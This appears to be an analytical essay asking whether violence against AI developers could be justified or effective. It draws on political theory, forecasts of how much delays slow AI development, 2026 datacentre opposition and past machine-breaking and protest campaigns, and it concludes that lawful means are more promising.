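Unlike most invaders, AI companies give people things they want. *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* argues that a people may give some priority to its own self-rule, so a country doesn't have to surrender to an invader just because the invader would govern it better. Accepting cheap medicine from an AI company therefore doesn't oblige anyone to accept its rule. But the benefits are a reason not to destroy whatever provides them. If hospitals run by AI prevented 10,000 deaths a year, a revolt that closed them for three years would result in 30,000 deaths, in addition to any deaths in the fighting.

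### Power and violence

Hannah Arendt, a German-American political theorist, distinguished power from violence in *On Violence* (1970). She defined power as people's ability to act together, which lasts only as long as they do. Violence depends on weapons and other tools. She thought that every loss of power invites violence, because those who feel it slipping away, whether rulers or ruled, are tempted to use force instead. But she argued that violence "can destroy power; it is utterly incapable of creating it".

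If Arendt was right, people losing their influence to AI would be most tempted by violence when it could help them least. They might destroy the organisations that run the AI systems, but that would not restore the skills and institutions people once used to govern. A movement that brings millions of people together has power in her sense even before it achieves any of its goals.

One could object that revolutionary armies have founded many states. Arendt would answer that the cooperation of soldiers and supporters founded them, not their guns. This makes her claim partly a matter of definition, but anyone planning a revolt against AI would still face the practical question of who could govern afterwards, and with whose support.

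Arendt wrote that no government had ever relied on violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought an army of robot soldiers could change that.

### A tyrant or a process

A leader who uses robot soldiers to seize power is carrying out a human takeover. Suppose a president cancels elections, jails judges and orders AI police to shoot anyone who protests. The president is responsible, the intent is visible, and no court is left to appeal to. This would meet Locke's conditions if most of the people agreed. Lang would also permit lethal resistance in principle, but would want leaders to weigh the likely deaths and the chance of success. Rodin would allow force too once the president started to kill or enslave people who had not resisted.

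Just war theory usually forbids a hopeless war. Lang admits that this can look like siding with bullies, since the stronger the bully, the harder it becomes to justify standing up to him. He defends the rule because leaders should not throw away the lives of soldiers and civilians. Resistance to a tyrant with an AI army would probably have the best chance of success before the machines had replaced the human soldiers, who might still refuse to take part.

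When humans lose control through a diffuse process, a revolt has no opponent to defeat. It would have to coerce millions of ordinary people who had done nothing worse than use a convenient tool. Changing what they all do takes laws or agreements that apply to everyone.

An aggressor could still emerge. If voters decided to take back control and officials or company leaders used fraud or armed force to stop them, those officials or leaders would be responsible for an unjust threat, and resisting them would be resisting tyrants. Until that happens, people who are losing their self-rule without losing anything vital may have a very serious political grievance, but it does not justify killing anyone.

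## Whether private violence could stop AI, and whether lawful means are exhausted

An attack on an AI developer would make people safer only if it stopped work that nobody else could take over, and if losing that work slowed the whole field, including companies in other countries. Somebody would then have to use the extra time to make AI safer or to pass laws that stop it.

### How quickly the industry replaces what it loses

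*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which Yudkowsky wrote in April 2026 after the attack on Altman's home, argues at length that the AI industry can replace almost anyone in it. Yudkowsky expects that if Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided superintelligence was too dangerous and tried to close the company, Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders ended all its AI research, the researchers would take jobs elsewhere. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it no longer wanted, because Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, can sell every one it produces. No single researcher holds an essential secret, either. If the person about to make the next advance died, somebody else would make a different advance a few months later.

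AI researchers often make the same argument about themselves, saying that giving up their enormous salaries would achieve little because someone else would take the job. Yudkowsky thinks they are right, whether or not this excuses them. Anyone who accepts the excuse should also accept that attacking a researcher would achieve little.

He probably makes replacement sound easier than it is. Companies would not pay such salaries if any competent person could do the work, and even a few months' delay counts. But rivals are close behind, so if the leading company disappeared, another would probably reach the same point within months. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months.

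Other countries would also keep developing AI. Yudkowsky imagines a world where large datacentres are legal only in Iceland. A company could still build superintelligence there, and people who had driven AI out of their own cities would be no safer from it.

### When partial success helps

Yudkowsky thinks only a worldwide halt to superintelligence development would help, because everyone would die if anyone anywhere succeeded in building it. He sees this as different from causes where people get results roughly in proportion to their efforts. Stopping one coal-fired power station means slightly less carbon dioxide in the air, even if all the others keep running. Someone who opposes abortion and gets one state to ban it may likewise believe that this prevents a thousand abortions a year.

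A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose five companies are trying to build superintelligence, each has a 90% chance of succeeding within ten years, and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

*1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%*

If one company closes and the other four carry on, the chance becomes:

*1 − 0.1⁴ = 99.99%*

Closing one of the five AI companies would barely change the risk, whereas closing one of five equal coal plants would cut their emissions by a fifth. Real companies do not progress independently, however. If the same unsolved problem is holding them all back, removing one changes nothing, but if the others mostly copy the leader, losing the leader might delay them by months.

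Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5% of AI research would make the rest take less than 5% longer, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it.

His argument assumes that any superintelligence would be deadly, whoever built it. If the danger instead depends on how carefully a company works, a law that made even one leading company more careful could help. An attack could increase the danger by setting back a careful company and leaving a reckless one in the lead. Partial success may also matter more against gradual disempowerment. A country that kept human judges and officials would preserve some human control even if its neighbours replaced theirs, unless competition forced it to do the same.

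One commenter under the essay thought Yudkowsky was too dismissive of local efforts. If delay makes a good outcome more likely, closing a leading laboratory could gain months for legislation or safety research. Local measures can also add up and encourage other places to copy them. Another commenter replied that some local efforts help build a coalition for global action, while others, including political violence, make it harder to build one.

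Yudkowsky's experience supports the case for lawful half-measures. When supporters of a national ban on new datacentres asked his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations. People can extend a law this way after hearing an objection, but an attack leaves no institution to extend.

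### What a six-week delay is worth

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and that no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January.

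The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, put the delay into its model the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. Each week of delay in training therefore postpones those capabilities by at most half a day. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its research in the meantime, and the postponed AI model can presumably use whatever the researchers discover.

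Repeated delays have a larger effect. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new leading model for research into better models. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. These delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

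These figures come from a model of planned delays during which research continues, so they do not estimate the effect of an attack. A disruption that also stopped research, or hit several companies at once, could cause a longer delay. Still, the figures show that stopping a visible activity for weeks does not necessarily delay the technology by as long.

The estimate also leaves out how people use the time. Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks on safety, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post said the company is moving a significant number of researchers to that work. After an attack, the same staff would probably be dealing with guards and police, and might be less willing to share their worries with outsiders.

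Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is much longer than the American lead over China, so the slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

### How violence could make things worse

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists ways attacks could increase the danger. It supports these predictions with general reasoning about institutions, not data.

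- Stigma. One attack could brand everyone who worries about AI as an extremist. Politicians would cancel meetings, and journalists would cover the crime and ignore the argument.
- Secrecy. Companies would cite security as a reason to classify research, cancel outside audits and weaken protection for whistleblowers.
- Securitisation. Governments would treat AI safety as a security threat, and defence agencies would decide in private what legislators now debate in public.
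- Faster racing. Executives who feared for their lives might hurry to finish, hoping that a technological lead would protect them.
- The collapse of US–China talks. China's government does not tolerate violence by private groups and would probably stop dealing with any movement associated with it.

Of the predicted effects of an attack, stigma and secrecy seem the most likely. Any company would tighten its security afterward, leaving outsiders with less of the evidence that lawful opposition depends on. It is more doubtful that companies would race faster, since a frightened executive might just as easily resign. Talks between the Chinese and US governments could survive, because the US would be prosecuting the attacker, but unofficial contacts between Chinese officials and Western safety groups might not.

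Yudkowsky also points out that some supporters of faster AI development taunt people who fear extinction for not being violent. He reasons that they would be afraid to do this if they thought violence would hurt their own cause. The taunts are weak evidence because they show at most what the people posting them believe. A commenter also pointed out that one of the posts he quoted was a joke making the same point as his essay.

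#### Replies to these predictions

A commenter under *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* objected that any violence would come from a separate faction, which would try to distinguish itself from the mainstream. Radical environmentalists have committed crimes with little effect, in the commenter's view, on ordinary climate activism. *You can't trust violence* draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that a few cases of arson and tree-spiking (driving metal into trees so that loggers cannot safely cut them) were enough to put the word "ecoterrorist" into the language and make environmentalists look more radical than they are. Neither writer measured public opinion, so both views rest on personal impressions.

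Attackers might also hope to stop AI through fear and publicity. *Taking political violence seriously* describes a friend of its author who said that if superintelligence were possible, he would want to kill everyone building it. The friend thought violence would frighten researchers into stopping and make the public take the danger seriously. The author calls this idea impractical, but thinks opponents of violence should answer it properly and finds it much more reasonable than Yudkowsky's comparison with killing puppies to cure cancer.

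The essay argues that a violent campaign large enough to matter would be harder to organise than a worldwide ban. Its members would have to keep it secret, and they could not build it up gradually, because the first attacks would put everyone on guard. Supporters of a ban can recruit openly and begin with smaller laws. The comparison is persuasive even for someone who thinks a ban is very unlikely, since such a violent campaign would be even less likely.

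Another commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* complained that the discussion is one-sided. People who favour terrorism won't post corrections, so mistakes in the case against it survive and spread. The author agreed. One of two AI systems asked to find mistakes had suggested presenting the best case for violence, but the author feared that someone would quote it out of context. The individual predictions therefore deserve caution. But anyone who proposes to hurt someone needs evidence that it would help, and doubts about the backlash are not evidence of that.

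### What people can do lawfully

Whether violence is necessary also depends on what lawful means can still achieve. As of December 2026, opponents of AI in the United States have public sympathy and have won local victories, but few US laws deal with superintelligence.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US citizens in June and July. Of those surveyed, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Majorities of both Democrats (80%) and Republicans (58%) wanted more regulation. Opposition to new datacentres in people's own areas had risen from 49% to 61% in about four months.

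People have acted on these views. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks such disputes. That was roughly as much as in all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups had grown from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

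The second-quarter total was lower, at 45 projects worth $68 billion, but TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) noted that this was more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reported a separate third-quarter count by the organisation Relae, which included only cancellations. Relae found that community pushback had stopped 16 projects worth about $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five.

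Some governments have gone beyond rejecting individual projects. On 14 July New York became the first state to halt construction of large datacentres, for up to a year, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes towns and counties that passed moratoriums before any developer had applied. One Arkansas county banned new datacentres until 2031 over concerns about its water supply. The governor of Texas paused new connections to the electricity grid and ordered an audit. Seventeen ballot measures about datacentres also advanced during the 2026 election cycle.

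These victories show that organised residents can beat very rich companies, but not that anyone has slowed AI much. A delayed datacentre may still be built, and a developer whom one county turns away may build in another. Yudkowsky's argument about replacement therefore applies to lawful obstruction too. Many residents object to higher electricity bills, noise and the use of local water rather than to superintelligence, so stopping one datacentre solves their problem. In the Annenberg survey, 60% of people who used AI heavily opposed local datacentres, compared with 64% of people who never used it.

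Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may give the Commission much less power over a dangerous system that a company keeps for its own use.

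In the United States, the main federal measure is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

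Employees of leading AI companies have also called for the ability to pace development, in a letter that Mowshowitz reported on in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei, several of Anthropic's co-founders and senior staff at OpenAI signed it. A company that stops alone risks letting a competitor take the lead, so employees who want to slow down have a reason to prefer rules that bind every company.

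Several groups outside the AI companies have written detailed plans to slow or halt AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a halt to dangerous advances and verify that each side complied.

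### Whether lawful means are captured or too slow

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked, "And when the Law refuses to act? What then?" The commenter argued that technology companies have more money for influencing politics than almost any other lobby and will use it to sabotage any effective law.

There is some evidence for this. The White House accord leaves much of the checking to its signatories, the companies it is supposed to restrain. When residents win, developers can go to court, and TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reported that some had already succeeded. Lawmakers in 14 other states considered bills to ban or delay datacentres. S&P Global counted six that had failed by July and one that a governor had vetoed. Even Amodei, who wants slower development, wrote in the post announcing Anthropic's delay that stopping or pausing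 AI is "both infeasible and undesirable".

Lawful action may also be too slow. Lifland and colleagues forecast that a company could rely on automated researchers alone at some point in 2027, which would leave little time for a treaty. Another commenter observed that governments have usually restricted dangerous technologies only after a clear demonstration of the danger. They agreed to protect the ozone layer after they had evidence of the damage, and took the first steps in nuclear arms control after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A comparable demonstration by a superintelligence might leave nobody to negotiate a response.

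Lawful means could therefore fail, but violence would be necessary only if it also improved the overall chance of success. Suppose that lawful campaigns have only a 5% chance of stopping dangerous AI in time, and that an attack has a 0.1% chance of doing so by itself. If the backlash reduced the campaigns' chance by a tenth, to 4.5%, the combined chance would be about 4.6%, which is lower than the 5% without the attack. The attack would help only if it reduced the campaigns' chance by less than about a fiftieth. These numbers are invented, but anyone who thinks violence is necessary has to make some assumption about each of them.

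Someone who thinks the campaigns have no chance of success would not count damage to them as a reason against violence. But a private group powerful enough to threaten AI development would face the armed forces of the United States, China and any other country that wanted to protect its AI industry. One reply to Yudkowsky's critics made this point and concluded that defeating those forces would be much harder than winning in a legislature.

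The record of 2026 also suggests that lawful campaigns may still have a chance. Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on datacentres in the first six weeks of the year, according to Data Center Watch, and both parties proposed statewide moratoriums. Maine's came within one vote in its House of becoming the first such ban in the country, months before New York acted. The companies' influence is a more serious obstacle at the federal level, but lack of time may be less of an obstacle than it seems. The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could already require American companies to pace their development, and that setting this up would take little time.

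## What past campaigns against technologies and governments achieved

People have attacked new technologies for centuries, and researchers have compared hundreds of violent and peaceful campaigns against governments. Most attacks on a technology failed to stop it, but a few held it back in one area for years.

### The Luddites

In 1811 textile workers in the English Midlands began breaking machines in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire followed in 1812. The Midlands workers destroyed about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 stocking frames (knitting machines), according to Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*.

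Many of these men had nothing against the machines themselves. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) describes much machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot", in which workers without a union damaged an employer's property to get better pay. It often succeeded. Miners in Northumberland burned pithead machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise.

The Luddites faced a much harsher government. It sent 12,000 soldiers against them, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's army in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. According to The National Archives' *Record revealed*, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. In 1814 Parliament also repealed the old apprenticeship laws and ended local officials' power to regulate wages, both protections the workers had wanted to keep. Saylor Academy concludes that English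 machine-breaking sped up the change the workers were fighting. This may overstate the Luddites' influence, because Parliament had been withdrawing such protections before their attacks began in 1811.

Other machine-breakers did gain time. Hobsbawm thinks that attacks by Wiltshire cloth finishers in 1802 certainly postponed mechanisation there, and petitioners complained in 1816 that machines absent from the town of Trowbridge during the war were now multiplying. In France, crowds around Rouen destroyed hundreds of spinning machines in 1789, and manufacturers largely put off mechanising for about a decade. Saylor Academy attributes this delay to manufacturers' fear that the revolutionary state would not protect them. A revolution and a long war would have discouraged investment anyway, but the contrast with England still suggests that state protection mattered, because English owners had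 the army's support and continued to mechanise.

### The Swing Riots

The best evidence that violence can delay a technology comes from English farms. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began smashing these machines, and the unrest grew into more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson and demands for higher wages. By the end of the year rioters had attacked 514 threshing machines. Farmers received threatening letters signed "Swing", which gave the riots their name.

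*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) showed that threshing machines helped to cause the riots. Unrest broke out in 26.1% of parishes known to have a machine and 13.6% of the others. That comparison could mislead, because farmers who expected trouble might have avoided buying machines, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers seldom grew on heavy clay, so parishes with lighter soil were more likely to have them. Those parishes had no more unrest than others before 1830, but they had more during the riots.

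*Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier discussion paper by the same economists (Voth and Caprettini 2017, revised 2019), tested whether the riots slowed the machines' return, which the journal article's main text does not address. They searched newspapers from eight years between 1832 and 1853 for advertisements that mentioned threshing or mowing machines, then compared parishes by their distance from the nearest machine attack. A parish at the average distance adopted 42% more machines than a parish where an attack had happened, and had a third more inventors who registered patents in the decade or so after the riots.

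These figures are weaker evidence than the ones on what caused the riots. The economists allowed for earlier machine use, population density and region, but they did not use the soil or anything similar to rule out other causes of the delay. The advertisements also missed most machines. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had appeared in the earlier advertisements. Farmers who feared arson might also have kept their machines and stopped advertising them.

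Historians who used other evidence also describe a delay. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, reports that in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s. Farmers who repaired or replaced theirs risked having their property burned. Hobsbawm thought the labourers of 1830 were the most effective machine-breakers of all.

The labourers who destroyed threshing machines had unusual advantages. Many farmers did not care much about keeping their machines, and some in Wiltshire left them in the open for the crowd to destroy. Magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the home secretary reminded them that the law protected machines like any other property. Farmers also paid local taxes that helped fund poor relief, so a farmer who laid off threshers might pay part of the saved wages back in taxes. Collins,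 an agricultural historian, found that many farmers set their machines aside to placate the labourers or because their landlords told them to.

Collins also offers labour supply as a rival explanation for the timing. The machines spread faster after 1835 as farms needed more labour, and faster still after 1850 as workers left the countryside. Some farmers may have done without machines in the 1830s simply because labour was plentiful. The riots probably caused some of the delay, but nobody knows how much.

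The courts responded by hanging 19 people, transporting 505 to Australia and imprisoning 644. Farmers had raised the labourers' wages out of fear, but soon cut them again.

#### The riots and the vote

The riots also affected national politics. Britain's 1831 general election was in effect a referendum on extending the vote. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared the election results with those of 1830. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards candidates who supported reform. On the most cautious estimate, the riots explain about half of the rise in those candidates' share of seats. Aidt and Franck think voters and local patrons who had seen the violence made concessions to head off a revolution.

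The labourers did not benefit directly, because the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to people with more property than they had. Violence also seems to have affected politicians less than voters. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied how members of Parliament voted on the reform bill in March 1831, when it passed by a single vote. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part, while violence in towns had some influence and violence in the countryside had none.

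### Bombs, arson and uprooted crops

Small groups or individuals have carried out most modern attacks on technology. Between 1978 and 1995 Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who wanted to bring down industrial society, posted or planted 16 bombs in the United States. They killed three people and injured 23. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if a leading newspaper published his 35,000-word manifesto. The Washington Post published it, and his brother recognised the ideas and went to the FBI, which arrested Kaczynski in 1996. He spent the rest of his life in custody. The manifesto gained many readers because of the bombings, and some still admire it, but there is no sign that the bombings slowed any technology.

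The Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front were loose networks of small cells that damaged property and said they tried not to hurt anyone. In 2002 the FBI blamed them for more than 600 crimes in the United States since 1996, with over $43 million in damage. In 1998 arsonists burned buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado to stop it expanding, but it expanded anyway. In 2001 arsonists burned a research centre at the University of Washington because they wrongly believed that a scientist there was genetically engineering poplar trees. The university rebuilt the centre. Federal prosecutors later broke up the main group of arsonists, and one member received a 13-year sentence. In 2006 Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which widened the law against campaigns that damage or threaten businesses that use animals.

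British animal-rights activists achieved more. In 2004 the University of Cambridge abandoned a planned primate research centre, partly because of the cost of security. Intimidation also drove a building contractor away from a new animal laboratory at Oxford. This delayed the work for more than a year, but the university opened the laboratory in 2008.

The most sustained campaign tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals. Activists harassed its staff, banks, insurers and suppliers, and many of those businesses stopped dealing with it. The Bank of England then gave the company an account, Parliament created new offences to protect animal research in 2005, and a court jailed one of the campaign's leaders for 11 years in 2009. The company survived. Its commercial partners were a weak point, but a state that wanted the work to continue could replace them.

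Attacks on genetically modified crops are harder to judge, because in much of Europe the opponents won. Activists tore up trial plots in several countries, often openly. This made research expensive. Bernauer and colleagues (2011) found that for every euro spent on research in a set of Swiss wheat trials, scientists had to spend another 78 cents on security. Over the same period, though, shoppers refused modified food, supermarkets stopped selling it, and European governments stopped approving new varieties for several years. The destruction may have driven some researchers away, but consumers and governments could have kept the crops out without it.

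None of this stopped the technology elsewhere. Genetically modified varieties now make up over 90% of the maize, soybeans and cotton that American farmers plant. In 2013, attackers in the Philippines destroyed a trial of "golden rice", which contains extra vitamin A. The government still approved the rice for cultivation in 2021, but opponents persuaded a court to revoke the permit in 2024.

Lawful campaigns have occasionally stopped a technology throughout a country. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to switch on its first nuclear power station, which was already complete. Just over 50% voted no, and the station never opened. Like the machine-breakers' successes, this one was limited to a single country, and other countries went on building reactors.

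### Violent and nonviolent campaigns compared

Individual cases can support almost any conclusion, so political scientists have compared large numbers of campaigns. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They classed each as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its full aims within about a year of its peak and clearly contributed to that outcome. By that standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

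Chenoweth and Stephan's main explanation is that far more people will join a peaceful movement. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants and the average violent one about 50,000. A large and varied crowd can strike or boycott, and is more likely to include relatives of the soldiers and officials the ruler depends on.

One objection is that the list may leave out peaceful failures. A war that kills thousands is recorded whether or not it succeeds, but historians may never hear of a protest movement that the police crushed in its first week. If 50 more nonviolent campaigns failed unnoticed for every 100 on the list, the nonviolent success rate would fall from 53% to about 35%. For it to fall to 26%, the rate for violent campaigns, the list would have to be missing 104 nonviolent failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns recorded, even if it left out no violent failures.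 Chenoweth and Stephan asked experts to look for omissions, so an error that large seems unlikely.

Movements choose their methods, which is harder to correct for. People may take up arms because a government is too brutal for protest to work. Violence would then have a poor record partly because it is used in the hardest cases. Statistical controls for a regime's strength can reduce this problem but not remove it.

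*Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), by the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, points out that crowds in many supposedly nonviolent uprisings threw stones, fought the police or burned buildings. During the Egyptian revolution of 2011, for example, protesters attacked police stations across the country. The paper also found that riots tended to go with political liberalisation in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. This casts serious doubt on the idea that a movement has to be perfectly peaceful to win. It gives less support to attacks by a small group, because the riots took place alongside mass movements.

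Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that 65% of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% have since 2010. Governments have learned to divide and outlast protesters, and recent campaigns have been smaller at their peak. But violent campaigns have become less successful too, and only 8% have succeeded since 2010.

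Terrorist groups usually fail to achieve their aims, according to most counts. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined the 42 policy aims of 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as terrorist organisations. The groups achieved three of those aims, or 7%. All the successes came from groups that attacked military targets more often than civilian ones. Abrahms thinks that when a group kills civilians, the public concludes that the group wants to destroy their society, whatever it demands, so concessions seem pointless.

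A list of groups that the US government considers dangerous is not a random sample and leaves out older movements that won, but a broader study had similar results. In *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of those that had ended without splintering, 10% had won, 43% had joined ordinary politics, and 40% had lost their key members to arrests and killings by police and intelligence services.

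### Votes and public opinion

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied how Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 affected voters. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. News coverage of these protests focused on civil rights, especially when police or white mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, coverage turned to crime and disorder.

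Places where riots break out differ from quieter places in many ways, so Wasow used the weather to isolate the effect of violence on voting. Riots followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, but rain kept people indoors in some areas. By comparing wetter places with drier ones, he estimated that the violence moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. He concluded that this shift probably decided the 1968 presidential election for Richard Nixon, who had campaigned on law and order.

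Riots do not always have that effect. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019), by Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands, compares local votes before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Support for spending on public schools rose, apparently because the riot led more Black and white residents with liberal views to take part in politics. In 1831, English voters also responded to riots by supporting reform. Frightened voters can try to remove a grievance or suppress the people who have it, and nobody can reliably predict which they will choose.

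Extremists may also make moderates look reasonable, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) describes two online experiments that tested this with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal-rights or climate movement. Some also read about another group in the same movement that used tactics such as property destruction or violence. Those participants saw the moderate group as less radical and supported it more, although everyone read the same description of it.

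This is the best experimental evidence that attacks could help a cause indirectly. But the participants answered questions immediately after reading about invented groups, without living through a real attack or months of news coverage, and without anyone trying to persuade them that the two groups were the same. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme tactics reduced support for the movement that used them (*The Activist's Dilemma*, 2020). The two results are compatible if the public can easily tell the groups apart.

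Real nonviolent campaigns have benefited little from armed allies. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined nonviolent campaigns that had an armed movement fighting for the same cause at the same time. On average, the armed movement had no direct effect on the chance of success, but it was associated with lower participation in the peaceful campaign, and high participation is one of the best predictors of success.

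### How far the evidence applies to AI

None of these datasets includes a campaign to halt a technology worldwide. The campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan studied usually faced one government, which could fall or withdraw its troops. Halting AI would need several rival governments to reach an agreement and keep to it for years after the protests ended. The 53% success rate is therefore not an estimate of the chance that peaceful protest will stop AI. The 26% rate for violent campaigns does not apply to people who attack AI companies either, since nearly all of those campaigns were rebellions with thousands of fighters.

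The findings about public opinion probably transfer better to AI, because voters and legislators are already deciding what to do about it, but applying them still takes care. Wasow studied white voters' reactions to Black protesters in the 1960s, and race shaped those reactions. Opposition to AI crosses party and racial lines, so the public might be more forgiving. On the other hand, the rioters of 1830 could frighten voters into concessions because an uprising was under way. A few people with firebombs don't threaten revolution, and a government could arrest them more easily than give in.

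The Swing Riots are a better guide to how violence might affect the technology itself. The labourers wanted winter work in their own villages, so delaying the use of threshing machines in Kent helped people there even while farmers elsewhere kept using them. A local delay to AI would likewise do more against gradual disempowerment than against extinction, which developers elsewhere could still cause.

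Even a local delay would be harder to achieve now. Threshing machines saved farmers only a modest amount, and many could do without them. The farmers who owned them also lived among the people who hated the machines. AI companies expect enormous profits, and their governments see AI as a source of national power. They are closer to the English mill owners whom the army protected, or to Huntingdon Life Sciences after the state decided to keep it open. The rioters of 1830 also had the support of whole villages and, as far as historians know, killed no one, so their success is no precedent for a lone attacker or for assassination.

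The labourers also had fewer alternatives to violence. At most 3% of the English population could vote before 1832, and farm labourers were not among them. The Swing rioters needed violence to win a local delay, whereas Americans who oppose datacentres have often won one lawfully.

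## How anti-AI violence arises and how much there has been

Police, prosecutors and researchers have linked only a few attacks since 2025 to anger or fear about AI. The motives seem to have varied widely, and much of what the public knows about these cases is accusations.

### From grievance to attack

Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath studies anti-technology extremism, the belief that technology threatens humanity and should be eradicated. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes grievances about AI that concern economic inequality, the power of institutions, and people's social and personal lives.

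The economic grievances are the most familiar. When AI replaces workers, they lose their wages and the respect that came with their skills, while a few companies collect the profits. People who live near a datacentre may get higher electricity bills but few jobs.

Political grievances come from the belief that governments have failed to control AI, or that they use it against their own citizens in policing and welfare. Fear of extinction is partly a political grievance, because it is unlikely to lead to violence unless someone also concludes that governments won't act in time. A personal grievance can be direct, as when a parent blames a chatbot for a child's suicide.

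People who suffer these harms often can't tell who caused them. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a briefing from a New York organisation that studies terrorism, calls this an "accountability gap". Suppose software rejects a disabled woman's benefits claim. The official she speaks to did not make the decision, the minister has never heard of her, and the programmers finished their work a year earlier. Each can honestly say someone else was responsible. She may then direct her anger at someone or something she can see, such as a famous chief executive, a councillor who voted for a datacentre, or the datacentre itself.

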